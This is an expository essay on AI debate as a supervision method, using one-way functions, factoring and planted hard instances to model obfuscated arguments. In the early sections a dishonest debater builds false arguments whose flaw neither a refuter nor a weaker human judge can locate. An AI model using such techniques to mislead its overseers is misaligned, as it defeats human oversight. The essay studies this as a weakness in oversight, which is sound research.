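# One-way functions and planted problems as models of false claims that are cheap to make and costly to refute

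## The question and the terms it needs

Modern cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Multiplying primes is therefore a standard candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output.

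False claims sometimes seem lopsided in the same way. A person can write a long, wrong argument in an afternoon, and a critic may need weeks to find the step that fails. The builder is the party that makes the false claim, and the refuter is the party that tries to show it is false. The work ratio is the refuter's work divided by the builder's work on the same claim. Honest critics can keep up if this ratio stays small, but not if it grows without limit as the claims get more complicated.

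### AI debate

How much harder a false claim is to refute than to make matters a great deal for AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge who is weaker than either system then decides who won, and one system's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems on the judge's verdicts, hoping that honesty is the winning strategy.

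In the first example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and defence, not a full list of considerations, and has to trust that a debater would have raised a better objection if there were one.

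For bigger questions, a debater offers a decomposition, a set of subclaims that together are supposed to imply the main claim. The opponent disputes one subclaim, the debater splits it further, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below some huge number *x*. The debater gives the count up to *x* and the count up to *x*/2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and the opponent names that half. The debater then gives the count up to the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process continues until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does only some addition and one primality test, although the judge could not do the full count.

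All of this depends on an opponent who can tell which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues assume in their theorems that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always can. Their hope for real systems depends on their central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

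### No factor below X, none above X

Two years later, in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a difficulty for debaters with limited computing power. They found it while running debates between people about physics problems, but they introduced it by asking whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published.

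The refuter, who is honest here, runs a primality test. Such tests can show that a number is composite (that it has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding a factor. The simplest one uses a theorem of Fermat's: if *N* is prime, then raising any smaller positive whole number to the power *N* − 1 and dividing by *N* leaves remainder 1. For example, dividing 2 to the power 90 by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement that detects composites this version misses, easily handles a number the size of RSA-2048. The refuter supports the result with a proof that the test is reliable when it reports a composite.

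The builder answers with a decomposition, arguing that there is no prime factor less than *X* and none greater than *X*, so there are no prime factors. Barnes and Christiano have the builder choose *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be the true one.

As stated, the first split lets the refuter identify a false claim without factoring the number. RSA-2048 is a product of two primes, one below its square root and one above. If *X* is larger than the square root, "none below *X*" must be false, and if *X* is smaller, "none above *X*" must be false. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the builder can fix this by claiming only that there is no prime factor up to the square root, and splitting that range at *X*. Exactly one of the two claims is then false, and the refuter doesn't know which.

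The refuter would have to factor the number to choose correctly in every round. The range up to the square root holds fewer than 2^1024 numbers, so 1,024 halvings reduce it to a single one. Any method that reliably picked the false half, the one containing the hidden prime, would find that prime after about a thousand picks and would therefore be a fast way to factor. A refuter who flips a coin in each round has roughly a one in 2^1024 chance of ending at the prime.

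*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with *q* intervals instead of two halves. The builder claims that each interval contains no factors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that at most two of these claims can be false, since the number has only two prime factors. A refuter who checks one interval at random has about a 1/*q* chance of picking the one that contains a given factor, and that chance shrinks by another factor of about *q* each time the builder splits the chosen interval again. With ten intervals and six rounds, the builder makes sixty claims, and a refuter who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the interval with a given factor in every round.

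These odds apply to a refuter who can do no better than guess, so they do not settle the cost ratio. If the number were even, the refuter would name the factor 2 and go straight to the interval that contains it, however many intervals the builder had drawn. The builder's protection comes from average-case hardness, which means that typical instances drawn from a stated distribution are hard, not only the worst ones. Whole numbers in general are not hard enough for this purpose, because half of them are divisible by 2 and a third by 3. For products of two large primes chosen at random, however, no polynomial-time factoring algorithm is known, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on there being none that works in practice. This is strong evidence that factoring is hard, but not a proof.

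### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call the builder's case an obfuscated argument, meaning an argument for a false conclusion with so many steps and so few flaws that neither debater can find a flaw. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the refuter can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

In an appendix, Barnes and Christiano give a version of the construction that uses only logic, without factoring. Suppose the builder wants to defend a false statement *F*. The builder picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the conditional is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the conditional is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and anyone unsure about *A* is unsure which.

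The builder then defends each half the same way. For "*A*", the builder picks a fresh coin-toss statement *B* and claims both "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that conditional holds, then *A*". A similar pair for the other half brings the total to four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is the false one with probability one quarter. Expanding every claim for twenty rounds would produce about a million claims in the last round, only one of them false, but the builder has to state only the two claims on the disputed path in each round.

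This recipe looks alarmingly easy, but it requires a steady supply of statements that the refuter knows as little about as the builder does. Knowledge about a real subject tends to be connected in ways that coin tosses are not. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary propositions under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

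### Knowing, finding and convincing

Whether the refuter of the RSA-2048 argument has failed depends on what it means to "resolve" a false claim. The word can mean knowing that the claim is false, finding the flaw in the argument for it, or convincing a judge, and these tasks take very different amounts of work.

The refuter can easily learn that the claim is false by running a primality test. In 2018, Irving and colleagues came close to distinguishing between knowing that a claim is false and refuting it, when they considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations. They wrote that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

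Finding the flaw is hard because it requires a particular witness, a short piece of information that settles a claim once presented. For the claim that an interval contains no factor, the witness is a factor in that interval, which the judge can check with one division. The primality test also produces a witness, a base whose power leaves the wrong remainder. That base refutes the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, but it doesn't help the refuter choose an interval to challenge. The refuter can therefore prove that the conclusion is false without being able to refute any particular step.

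Whether the refuter can convince a judge depends on the rules and on what the judge can follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that under the classic rules, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so an obfuscated argument wins. A more lenient judge might listen when the refuter says, "There is a mistake in there, but I can't tell you where," but the builder can say the same about the proof behind the primality test. Spot checks barely help, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step in an honest one is. If one step in a million is false and the judge checks a thousand at random, the false argument passes 99.9% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that an argument is correct.

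For RSA-2048 in particular, though, the refuter should be able to win. Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would present a problem for debate, and offered it as a simplified illustration. The refuter can point out that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in that proof, there probably isn't one, whereas a factor could stay hidden in the builder's intervals indefinitely. A judge who accepts this difference can refuse to credit arguments of the builder's type. Barnes made the same point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, adding that the proof would not be very long.

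So the example shows that finding the flaw takes far more work than making the false claim, as long as factoring is hard, but it doesn't show that winning the debate does. Barnes and Christiano worried about cases where the refuter has no equivalent of the primality test to show the judge. They thought they had seen such cases in their physics debates, where they could not tell dishonest arguments from honest ones by their form. However, Barnes told Filan that the group had not robustly shown this by experiment.

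### A builder with the secret and a builder without it

Two kinds of builder could make the interval argument. One privately picks two large primes, multiplies them, and announces that the product has no factors. This builder knows which interval is false because they hold a trapdoor, secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy. The other copies RSA-2048 from a published list and runs the same primality test as the refuter, so they know only that the argument has a flaw somewhere.

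Under Barnes and Christiano's definition, neither debater can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so only the builder without the secret has made one. The refuter's job is equally hard whether or not the builder knows the secret, but the remedies differ because a secret can leak, and in AI debate the two sides may be copies of one model. When a commenter on Prover-Estimator Debate asked what happens if the builder knows where the flaw is and the refuter doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with access to the same heuristics. He thought that if the refuter can also read the builder's reasoning or context, the builder should not be able to hide things. He expected this to break down if the builder is much stronger or very different, and that the refuter would then be unable to answer some arguments.

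A builder without the secret doesn't know where the flaw is, so reading that builder's mind would not reveal it. But this builder has to get the hard problem from somewhere. RSA-2048 is hard because somebody else chose two primes and kept them private. A builder who wants to defend a false claim about physics or law has no list of hard problems to choose from, and may be unable to tell whether a good refuter would quickly find a flaw in a decomposition that looks impenetrable today.

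The problem was still open in October 2026, when Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that identifying the flawed subproblems in an argument may take much more computation than creating them. They wrote that this is harmless if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but a serious obstacle if their power is limited, as it will be in practice. Factoring shows that a gap of this kind very probably exists for one carefully chosen family of claims. The question is whether builders can produce such claims on demand, with or without a secret, about the subjects people actually argue over. Agap this wide also raises the question of whether a refuter who knows that a claim is false but cannot find the flaw can convince the judge in some way that takes less computation.

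## One-way functions: false claims that are cheap to make and costly to refute

The builder in the factoring example had to take a hard problem from a published list, but anyone with a one-way function can make a new one, along with a false claim about it, in a fraction of a second. These claims are about strings of bits, not physics or law, but they show how many times more work it can take to refute a false claim than to make it, and what a judge can do about it.

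### Definitions

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, illustrated one-way functions with a login scheme that they credited to R. M. Needham. If a computer stores a list of passwords, anyone who steals the list can log in as any user. The computer can instead store *f*(password), where *f* is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. At each login it applies *f* to what the user types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief can't log in by typing the stored value, because the computer applies *f* to that as well. Diffie and Hellman wanted computing *f* to take at most about a million instructions, ten cents' worth at 1976 prices, and reversing it to take at least 10^30, which is 10^24 times as many.

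They defined a function as one-way if *f*(*x*) is easy to compute for every *x*, yet for almost every output *y* it is infeasible to find any *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*. Such an *x* is a preimage of *y*. Modern textbooks make "easy", "almost every" and "infeasible" exact. Garg (2024), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, requires that some polynomial-time algorithm computes *f*, and that every polynomial-time algorithm *A*, even one that makes random choices, almost always fails to invert it. For a random *x* of *n* bits and any constant *c*, once *n* is large enough,

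Pr[ *A*(1^*n*, *f*(*x*)) is a preimage of *f*(*x*) ] < 1/*n*^*c*.

A probability that shrinks this fast is negligible. For example, 2^−*n* is negligible and 1/*n*^3 is not. The definition cannot require a probability of zero, because an algorithm that always gives the same answer is right with probability at least 2^−*n*. The input 1^*n*, a row of *n* ones, gives *A* enough time to write down an answer. Without it, the function that returns the length of *x* would count as one-way, because its output is so short that an algorithm limited to time polynomial in the output's length could not write down a preimage.

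The definition concerns only large *n*, so a function can satisfy it and still be easy to invert on 512-bit inputs, as Goldwasser and Bellare point out in their lecture notes *Cryptography*. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

A trapdoor function is a one-way function with a secret that lets whoever holds it invert the function at any output. RSA is the best-known candidate. The person setting it up picks primes *p* and *q*, publishes *n* = *pq* and an exponent *e*, and defines *f*(*x*) as the remainder when *x*^*e* is divided by *n*. The trapdoor is a number *d* for which *ed* leaves remainder 1 on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, with *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, that person can publish *n* = 33 and *e* = 3 and keep *d* = 7 secret. The function sends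 4 to 31, because 4^3 = 64 leaves remainder 31 on division by 33. Inverting it gives 4 again, because 31^7 leaves remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can also compute *d*, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

Diffie and Hellman compared a trapdoor to the combination of a lock. The owner opens the lock in seconds only because they know the combination, and an owner who forgets it has no advantage over anyone else.

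A builder who wants to make only one false claim doesn't need a trapdoor. They can pick *x* first and compute *y* = *f*(*x*), so they know a preimage when they claim that *y* has none. If they then delete *x*, they still know that the claim is false, but neither side can refute it.

### A false claim for the price of one hash

Suppose the builder picks a random 256-bit string *x*, publishes *y* = *f*(*x*), and claims that no 256-bit string produces *y*. The claim is false, and the builder needed 256 coin tosses and one evaluation of *f* to make it. To refute it, the refuter has to find a preimage of *y*.

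Let *f* be a hash function, a program that turns its input into a scrambled string of fixed length, here 256 bits. Cryptographers often model a good hash as a random function, as if coin tosses had fixed the output for each input. In that model, no method of finding an input that gives a particular output is faster than trying inputs one after another. Each try succeeds with a probability of about one in 2^256, so the refuter needs about 10^77 tries, or about 10^77 times as much work as the claimant. At 10^21 hashes per second, this would take about 10^38 times the age of the universe. Diffie and Hellman calculated that an output made by hashing a chosen input has two preimages (inputs that produce it) on average, the chosen one and another by accident. The second preimage halves the refuter's work, which makes no practical difference.

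The builder can also lower the ratio by choosing a shorter *x*. If *x* is 40 bits long, and the claim is that no 40-bit string produces *y*, the refuter needs about 550 billion tries on average, which takes nine minutes at a billion tries per second. At 60 bits the search takes 18 years. Each extra bit takes the builder one more coin toss and doubles the refuter's work.

The refuter of the RSA-2048 argument could run a primality test and learn that the conclusion was false, but here the refuter can't learn even that. If the builder had chosen *y* by tossing coins instead of computing it from some *x*, the claim that no 256-bit string produces *y* would be true about 37% of the time, and *y* would look the same as one computed from an *x*.

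Yet the refutation is just *x*, which fits on one line, and the judge can check it by applying *f* once. Diffie and Hellman noted that the same is true of codebreaking in general, because anyone can quickly test a proposed key if the system enciphers and deciphers quickly. So a short, easily checked refutation can exist even when finding it would take more computation than anyone has. Debate rules that keep statements short leave the refuter plenty of room to state *x*, but don't supply the computation needed to find it.

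Some functions are hard to invert only some of the time. Multiplication is an example, because even numbers are easy to factor. Goldwasser and Bellare show that if every efficient algorithm fails on at least a modest fraction of a function's outputs, then applying the function to many independent inputs and listing all the results gives a proper one-way function.

A builder can use the same trick when wording the claim. Suppose the builder publishes a hundred outputs, each with an independent 10% chance of being hard to invert. If the builder claims that none of them has a preimage, the refuter only has to invert the easiest one. If the claim is that at least one has no preimage, the refuter must invert all hundred, and the chance that all of them are easy to invert is about one in 38,000.

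### A claim that nobody else can guess

A one-way function doesn't necessarily hide every part of its input. For example, if *g* is one-way, so is the function that takes two strings, *p* and *x*, and outputs *p* and *g*(*x*), because inverting it requires inverting *g*. But this function's output reveals half of its input, so a builder who lied about a bit of *p* would be caught immediately.

A careful builder therefore lies about a hard-core bit, a yes-or-no property that is easy to compute from the input but that no efficient algorithm can guess from the output noticeably better than 50–50. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, proved that every one-way function has such a bit once it has been padded with a string *p* as above. The bit is 0 if the number of positions where *p* and the input *x* both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For *x*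 = 1011 and *p* = 1101, both strings have a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the bit is 0.

The proof shows that anyone who could guess this bit could also invert *g*. Suppose first that a program, given *g*(*x*), gets the bit right for every *p*. If *p* has a 1 in the third position and 0s elsewhere, the program returns the third bit of *x*. Running the program once for each position in this way recovers all of *x*.

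A program that is right only 90% of the time might fail on exactly these questions. We can instead ask it about a random *p*, then about the same *p* with its third bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the third bit of *x* is 1. The program gets both answers right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of *p* reliably gives the third bit.

The vote fails when the program is only slightly better than chance. For that case, Goldreich and Levin build *x* one bit at a time. They keep a list of possible beginnings that match the program's guesses better than chance, and prove that the list stays short. They then compute *g* on each finished candidate to find the right one. Since *g* is one-way, no efficient program can recover *x*, so none can guess the bit even slightly better than chance.

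If *y* had two preimages with different hidden bits, a claim about "the" hidden bit would be neither true nor false. The builder avoids this with a one-way permutation, a one-way function that rearranges its inputs so that every output has exactly one preimage. The classic candidate raises a fixed number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. For the number 2 and the prime 11, the exponents 1 to 10 give remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each number from 1 to 10 appears once. Assuming that the best reversal method they knew was close to optimal, Diffie and Hellman estimated that with a 200-bit prime, computing the function takes at most 400 multiplications and reversing it takes about 10^30 operations. Faster reversal methods exist now, so primes have to be much longer.

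Suppose the builder works out that the hidden bit is 0 and announces that it is 1. Without *x*, neither a refuter nor the judge can do better than toss a coin. Nobody can refute the claim, but a judge who understands the situation should still give it a 50% chance of being true, because the builder's unsupported announcement is no reason to change that estimate.

### Demanding the witness

The login scheme handles this problem by putting the burden of proof on the claimant. The computer denies access to anyone who can't provide the password, without having to prove that they are an impostor.

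A judge can likewise require anyone who says that the hidden bit is 1 to show *x*. The judge then applies *f*, checks that the result is *y*, and computes the bit from *x*. Only one *x* passes, so a lying claimant can't comply, but an honest claimant who chose *x* already has it. This reverses the classic debate rule, which puts the burden on the refuter.

The more likely an honest claimant would be to have the witness, the more silence should count against a claimant. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and someone making a true claim would produce *x* 95% of the time. If the claimant produces nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 5%. If someone making a true claim would have *x* only 10% of the time, it falls only to 47%. When nobody could be expected to have *x*, silence is not evidence either way, and the judge should stay undecided, which at least keeps the builder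 from winning.

So the defence covers claims that, if true, have a short witness we could expect an honest claimant to have.

| Claim | Witness if true | Witness if false | Does demanding a witness help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*y* has a preimage" | The preimage | None known | Yes, if an honest claimant would have it |
| "The hidden bit is 1" | The preimage | The preimage | Yes, if an honest claimant would have it |
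| "*N* has no factor in this interval" | All the prime factors of *N* | A factor in the interval | Only if an honest claimant would know the factors |
| "*y* has no preimage" | None known | The preimage | No |
| "Nobody can break this cipher" | None known | A working attack | No |

The full factorisation of RSA-2048 would settle every claim in the builder's interval argument, but neither debater has it, so the judge should stay undecided about each interval. The refuter's claim that the number is composite comes with a witness from the primality test. If the judge accepts only claims that come with witnesses, the refuter wins.

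A builder who can choose the wording will prefer claims that something doesn't exist, since even an honest person often can't produce a witness for those. For example, a programmer could write a program that prints "safe" unless the input's hash equals *y*, then claim that it always prints "safe". If the programmer got *y* by hashing a secret *x*, the claim is false. An honest programmer who chose *y* at random couldn't prove the claim either, but could delete the line that mentions *y*. A judge can sometimes ask for such a rewrite when there is no witness to request.

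Claims about the security of ciphers can't be rewritten so easily. Diffie and Hellman remarked that almost any simple transformation makes a text look meaningless, and that a critic who thinks the meaning is recoverable then faces "an arduous demonstration". Cryptographers responded by inviting skilled attackers to try to break the ciphers, and they broke many supposedly secure systems. Honest arguments in ordinary language often lack a short witness too, so a judge can't always demand one.

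### Smaller gaps

A ratio far smaller than 10^77 is enough for a builder to make a false claim hard to refute. Suppose that making a false claim takes *n* steps and refuting it takes *n*². On a machine that runs a billion steps per second, a claim that takes one second to make takes 32 years to refute, and one that takes a minute to make takes 114,000 years. With a thousand such machines, the refuter needs 12 days for the first claim and 114 years for the second.

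Even this gap heavily favours the builder in a debate between equals. If each side can run at most 10^12 steps, the builder can make refutation exceed that limit by using slightly more than 10^6 steps, about a millionth of the limit.

Quadratic gaps can also arise without computers. If someone writes 200 statements and exactly two of them contradict each other, a critic has 19,900 pairs to compare, which would take more than 300 hours at a minute each. A critic who can sort the statements by subject will finish much sooner, so the gap depends on the critic having no such shortcut.

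In 1974, Ralph Merkle found a cryptographic scheme that takes quadratically more work to break than to use. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes this scheme and a variant he published in 1978. In the variant, Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret while Eve listens to everything they send. Alice sends Bob *n* puzzles, each of which hides a different secret and takes about *n* steps to solve. Bob solves one at random and sends back a hash of its secret, which tells Alice which puzzle he chose. Alice and Bob each do about *n* steps of work, but Eve doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked, so on average she has to solve about half of them, which takes about *n*²/2 steps. If Alice and Bob then tell a judge something false about their secret, Eve has to do all that work to prove them wrong.

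The scheme also requires a lot of communication between Alice and Bob, because Alice has to send all *n* puzzles. Diffie and Hellman estimated that if the setup messages could total only a million bits, Eve's work would be about 10,000 times theirs. They considered this ratio too small for most uses, but thought a ratio of a million would be valuable. Merkle argued that such schemes improve as computers get faster, because honest users can handle a larger *n* and the ratio grows with it.

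Barak and Mahmoody proved that schemes of this type can offer at most a quadratic gap. They assume that Alice, Bob and Eve can all query the same random function, and that Alice and Bob make at most *n* queries each. Alice and Bob can share a secret only through queries that they both made, so Eve needs to find those. She uses the messages so far to work out which queries Alice or Bob is reasonably likely to have made, with a probability of at least about 1 in 100*n*, and makes those queries herself. Alice and Bob make at most 2*n* queries in total, so Eve can expect to make only some constant times *n*². Earlier work had not ruled out a scheme that takes 10^9 operations to run and 10^54 to break. The new attack reduces the 10^54 to about 10^18, times a constant.

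This limit applies to two people who have to agree on a secret in public. A single builder who lies about their own *x* doesn't have to agree on a secret with anyone, so the full ratio of 10^77 still applies. Diffie and Hellman's key exchange also avoids the limit because it uses the algebra of powers and remainders instead of a random function, but attackers might be able to exploit that algebra.

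Fine-grained cryptography studies polynomial gaps such as *n* against *n*², partly because these gaps could exist even if ordinary one-way functions do not. LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2019), in *Public-Key Cryptography in the Fine-Grained Setting*, built a key exchange from the Zero-*k*-Clique puzzle. The puzzle has *k* groups of *n* points, with a random number on each line between points in different groups. The solver must pick one point from each group so that the numbers on the lines between them sum to zero. The best known methods take about *n*^*k* steps, but anyone can create a puzzle with a known solution by choosing the points first and adjusting one number to make the sum zero.

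Alice and Bob each publish a list of *m* puzzles, with solutions hidden at about √*m* random positions. On average, the two lists have one of these positions in common, and that position becomes their secret. Each finds it by solving the other's puzzles only at the positions they chose for their own list, while Eve has to work through the whole list. If the honest parties do *N* steps of work, Eve needs about *N*^1.25 when *k* = 3 and close to *N*^1.5 when *k* is large. LaVigne and colleagues also have a version that approaches *N*². *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) lists achieving a better than quadratic gap as an open problem.

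Polynomial gaps can shrink as algorithms improve. Diffie and Hellman gave an example using matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying a list of *n* numbers by an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes about *n*² operations, and inverting the matrix took about *n*³ with the methods they considered, a ratio of *n*. In *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026) study a similar one-way function, in which the builder publishes a matrix *M* and the product *Mx*, and the refuter has to solve for *x*. They prove that a method for quickly solving even a small fraction of random cases could be extended to almost every matrix with moderately more computation. So if the problem is hard for more than a tiny fraction of matrices, a builder who picks *M* at random can rely on getting a hard case.

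Solving such a system has become much easier since 1976. The time needed depends on how fast computers can multiply matrices. Couteau and colleagues report that the established methods take fewer than *n*^2.372 operations. They add that OpenAI recently announced a bound of about *n*^2.25 for complex numbers, and that a later preprint proposes the same bound for other number systems, including the finite ones used in cryptography. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the refuter once needed 10,000 times as many operations as the builder. The established methods have reduced that to about 31 times as many, and the announced bound would reduce it to 10. With a method that took close to *n*² operations, the refuter would need hardly more work than the builder.

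## When hard instances can be made to order

A builder who publishes a hash relies on the unproved assumption that the hash function is one-way. Complexity theorists have worked out that if one-way functions did not exist, a builder who needs to know the secret could do very little, but one who doesn't need to know it might still make claims that nobody can refute.

Their results concern NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P, the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to find values that make a formula true, where the formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". An instance is a single case of a problem, such as one formula. A builder can claim that a formula has no solution when it does have one, and any solution is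 a witness that the claim is false.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described five worlds, each consistent with everything mathematicians had proved at the time. He illustrated them with the story of the teacher who asked the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. In his version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss with a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to show the class the answer afterwards, so he must build a problem whose answer he knows.

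In Algorithmica, P = NP. Gauss can turn any method for checking an answer into a method for finding one, so Grouse cannot stump him. Impagliazzo left aside the possibility that the finding method takes something like *n*^100 steps, which is polynomial but useless.

In Heuristica, hard instances exist but are hard to find. Grouse, the builder, might need a week to find a problem that Gauss, the refuter, can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Grouse works longer than Gauss in this example only because Impagliazzo gives Gauss an advantage for his genius. In general, the builder's advantage in Heuristica is at most polynomial. That still allows a quadratic gap, which is enough to defeat a refuter with an equally fast computer.

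Problems can also become progressively harder in Heuristica, because the time needed to solve a problem depends on how long somebody took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. All the time spent so far then counts as time spent thinking up the next problem, so the total triples with each one. Solving the tenth takes almost 40,000 times as long as thinking up the first.

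In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist and Grouse can finally beat Gauss. He picks an input, computes the function's output, and asks Gauss to find a preimage of that output. In Cryptomania, two people can also agree on a secret while everyone listens. Grouse and his favourite student can choose a problem by talking in front of the class, and both will know the answer while Gauss does not. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, since nobody had broken RSA, but he called the evidence for public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

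The table shows where a builder can create a large gap, meaning the refuter's work grows faster than any polynomial in the builder's work.

| World | What holds there | Large gap if the builder must know the solution? | Large gap if the builder need not know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | No | No |
| Pessiland | Typical instances are hard, but one-way functions do not exist | No | Yes |
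| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Yes | Yes |

### Pessiland

Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of the five. People there can't solve many of the problems they care about, and they can't use the difficulty for cryptography either. Grouse can easily set problems that neither Gauss nor Grouse can solve.

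No method of making solved problems can help Grouse. Suppose he has a program that tosses coins and prints a problem together with its solution. Since one-way functions don't exist, Gauss can invert the function that takes the coin tosses and returns only the problem. He finds a sequence of tosses that leads to the problem, runs Grouse's program on it, and reads off a solution. The sequence may differ from the one Grouse used, but every sequence that leads to this problem comes with a correct solution. Inverting the function takes Gauss roughly as long as running the program took Grouse, so the ratio of Gauss's time to Grouse's stays low.

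A builder who must know the secret therefore needs a one-way function, and Minicrypt shows that one is enough. In principle, the builder doesn't have to guess which function is one-way, because *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* describes a single generator of solved instances that defeats every polynomial-time refuter if any generator does.

In Pessiland, a builder who doesn't need the secret can still make false claims that are hard to refute. They draw a formula from a hard distribution and announce that it has no solution. If half of these formulas have solutions, half of the announcements are false, and no efficient refuter can reliably find the solutions that would refute them. The builder doesn't know which announcements are false either, which matters if they want to defend a particular falsehood but may not if they want to spread confusion.

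### Random instances are hard enough

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, proved that an ingenious generator gains at most a polynomial factor over drawing instances at random. If some efficient generator produces hard-on-average instances of some NP problem, then uniformly random instances of certain fixed problems, including special versions of tiling and graph colouring, are hard on average too.

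The proof is difficult because a generator may produce some instances far more often than others, in a pattern nobody can compute. Impagliazzo and Levin use hashing to disguise such an instance as a random string. Suppose the generator tosses 100 coins, and 2^60 of the 2^100 possible sequences produce a particular instance. That instance then appears with probability 2^−40, so about 40 bits are enough to identify it.

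The person converting the puzzle hashes it down to 41 bits and takes a random sample of 2^40 coin sequences, about one of which should lead to the puzzle. The new problem is to find a sequence in the sample that leads to a puzzle with this hash, and to solve that puzzle. There is a reasonable chance that only the original puzzle fits. The hash looks like a random string, so a program that solves the new problem on random strings will usually solve the original puzzle too. The person may not know how long to make the hash, because that depends on how likely the puzzle was. They can guess the length, check the solution, and try again if it is wrong.

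If the fixed problems are easy on average, any instance that someone can produce in time *t* can be solved in time polynomial in *t*, and the builder is in Heuristica. If they are hard on average, the builder can get hard instances by drawing them at random. But someone who draws an instance this way doesn't know its solution, so the theorem helps only a builder who doesn't need to know the solution. Impagliazzo and Levin describe this as the difference between problems that are hard for someone else and problems that are hard for oneself.

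The choice of problem still matters, because researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems, the NP problems to which every other NP problem can be converted.

They also found that if one-way functions don't exist, anyone who watches a sequence produced by an unknown efficient process can almost always estimate the probability of each possible next value. A refuter could therefore learn to predict a builder's output by watching it.

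### Instances aimed at one solver

In Heuristica, a refuter cannot rely on one polynomial-time SAT program forever. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that, if P ≠ NP, a procedure can use the code of any polynomial-time program that is supposed to decide whether formulas have solutions to produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong. The guarantee holds for infinitely many formula lengths, though not necessarily for all.

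The procedure uses the program to find the program's own mistakes. It first tries to turn every "yes" into a solution. When the program returns "yes" for a formula, the procedure runs it on two versions of that formula, one with the first variable set to false and one with it set to true. It continues with whichever version gets a "yes", fixing one variable at a time. This may produce a full set of values, which is easy to check. If the program instead returns "yes" for a formula but "no" for both of its versions, at least one of those three answers is wrong.

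The procedure then writes a new formula, Φ, which has a solution exactly when this search misses some solvable formula of length *n*. It can do this because the program is efficient, so a formula of moderate length can describe its whole computation. Since P ≠ NP, the search must miss something at infinitely many lengths, and at those lengths Φ has a solution. The procedure now runs the search on Φ:

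- If the program answers "no", it is wrong about Φ.
- If its answers contradict each other, the three formulas involved include a mistake.
- If the search finds a solution to Φ, that solution contains a solvable formula that the search misses. Running the search on that formula gives either a wrong "no" or another contradiction.

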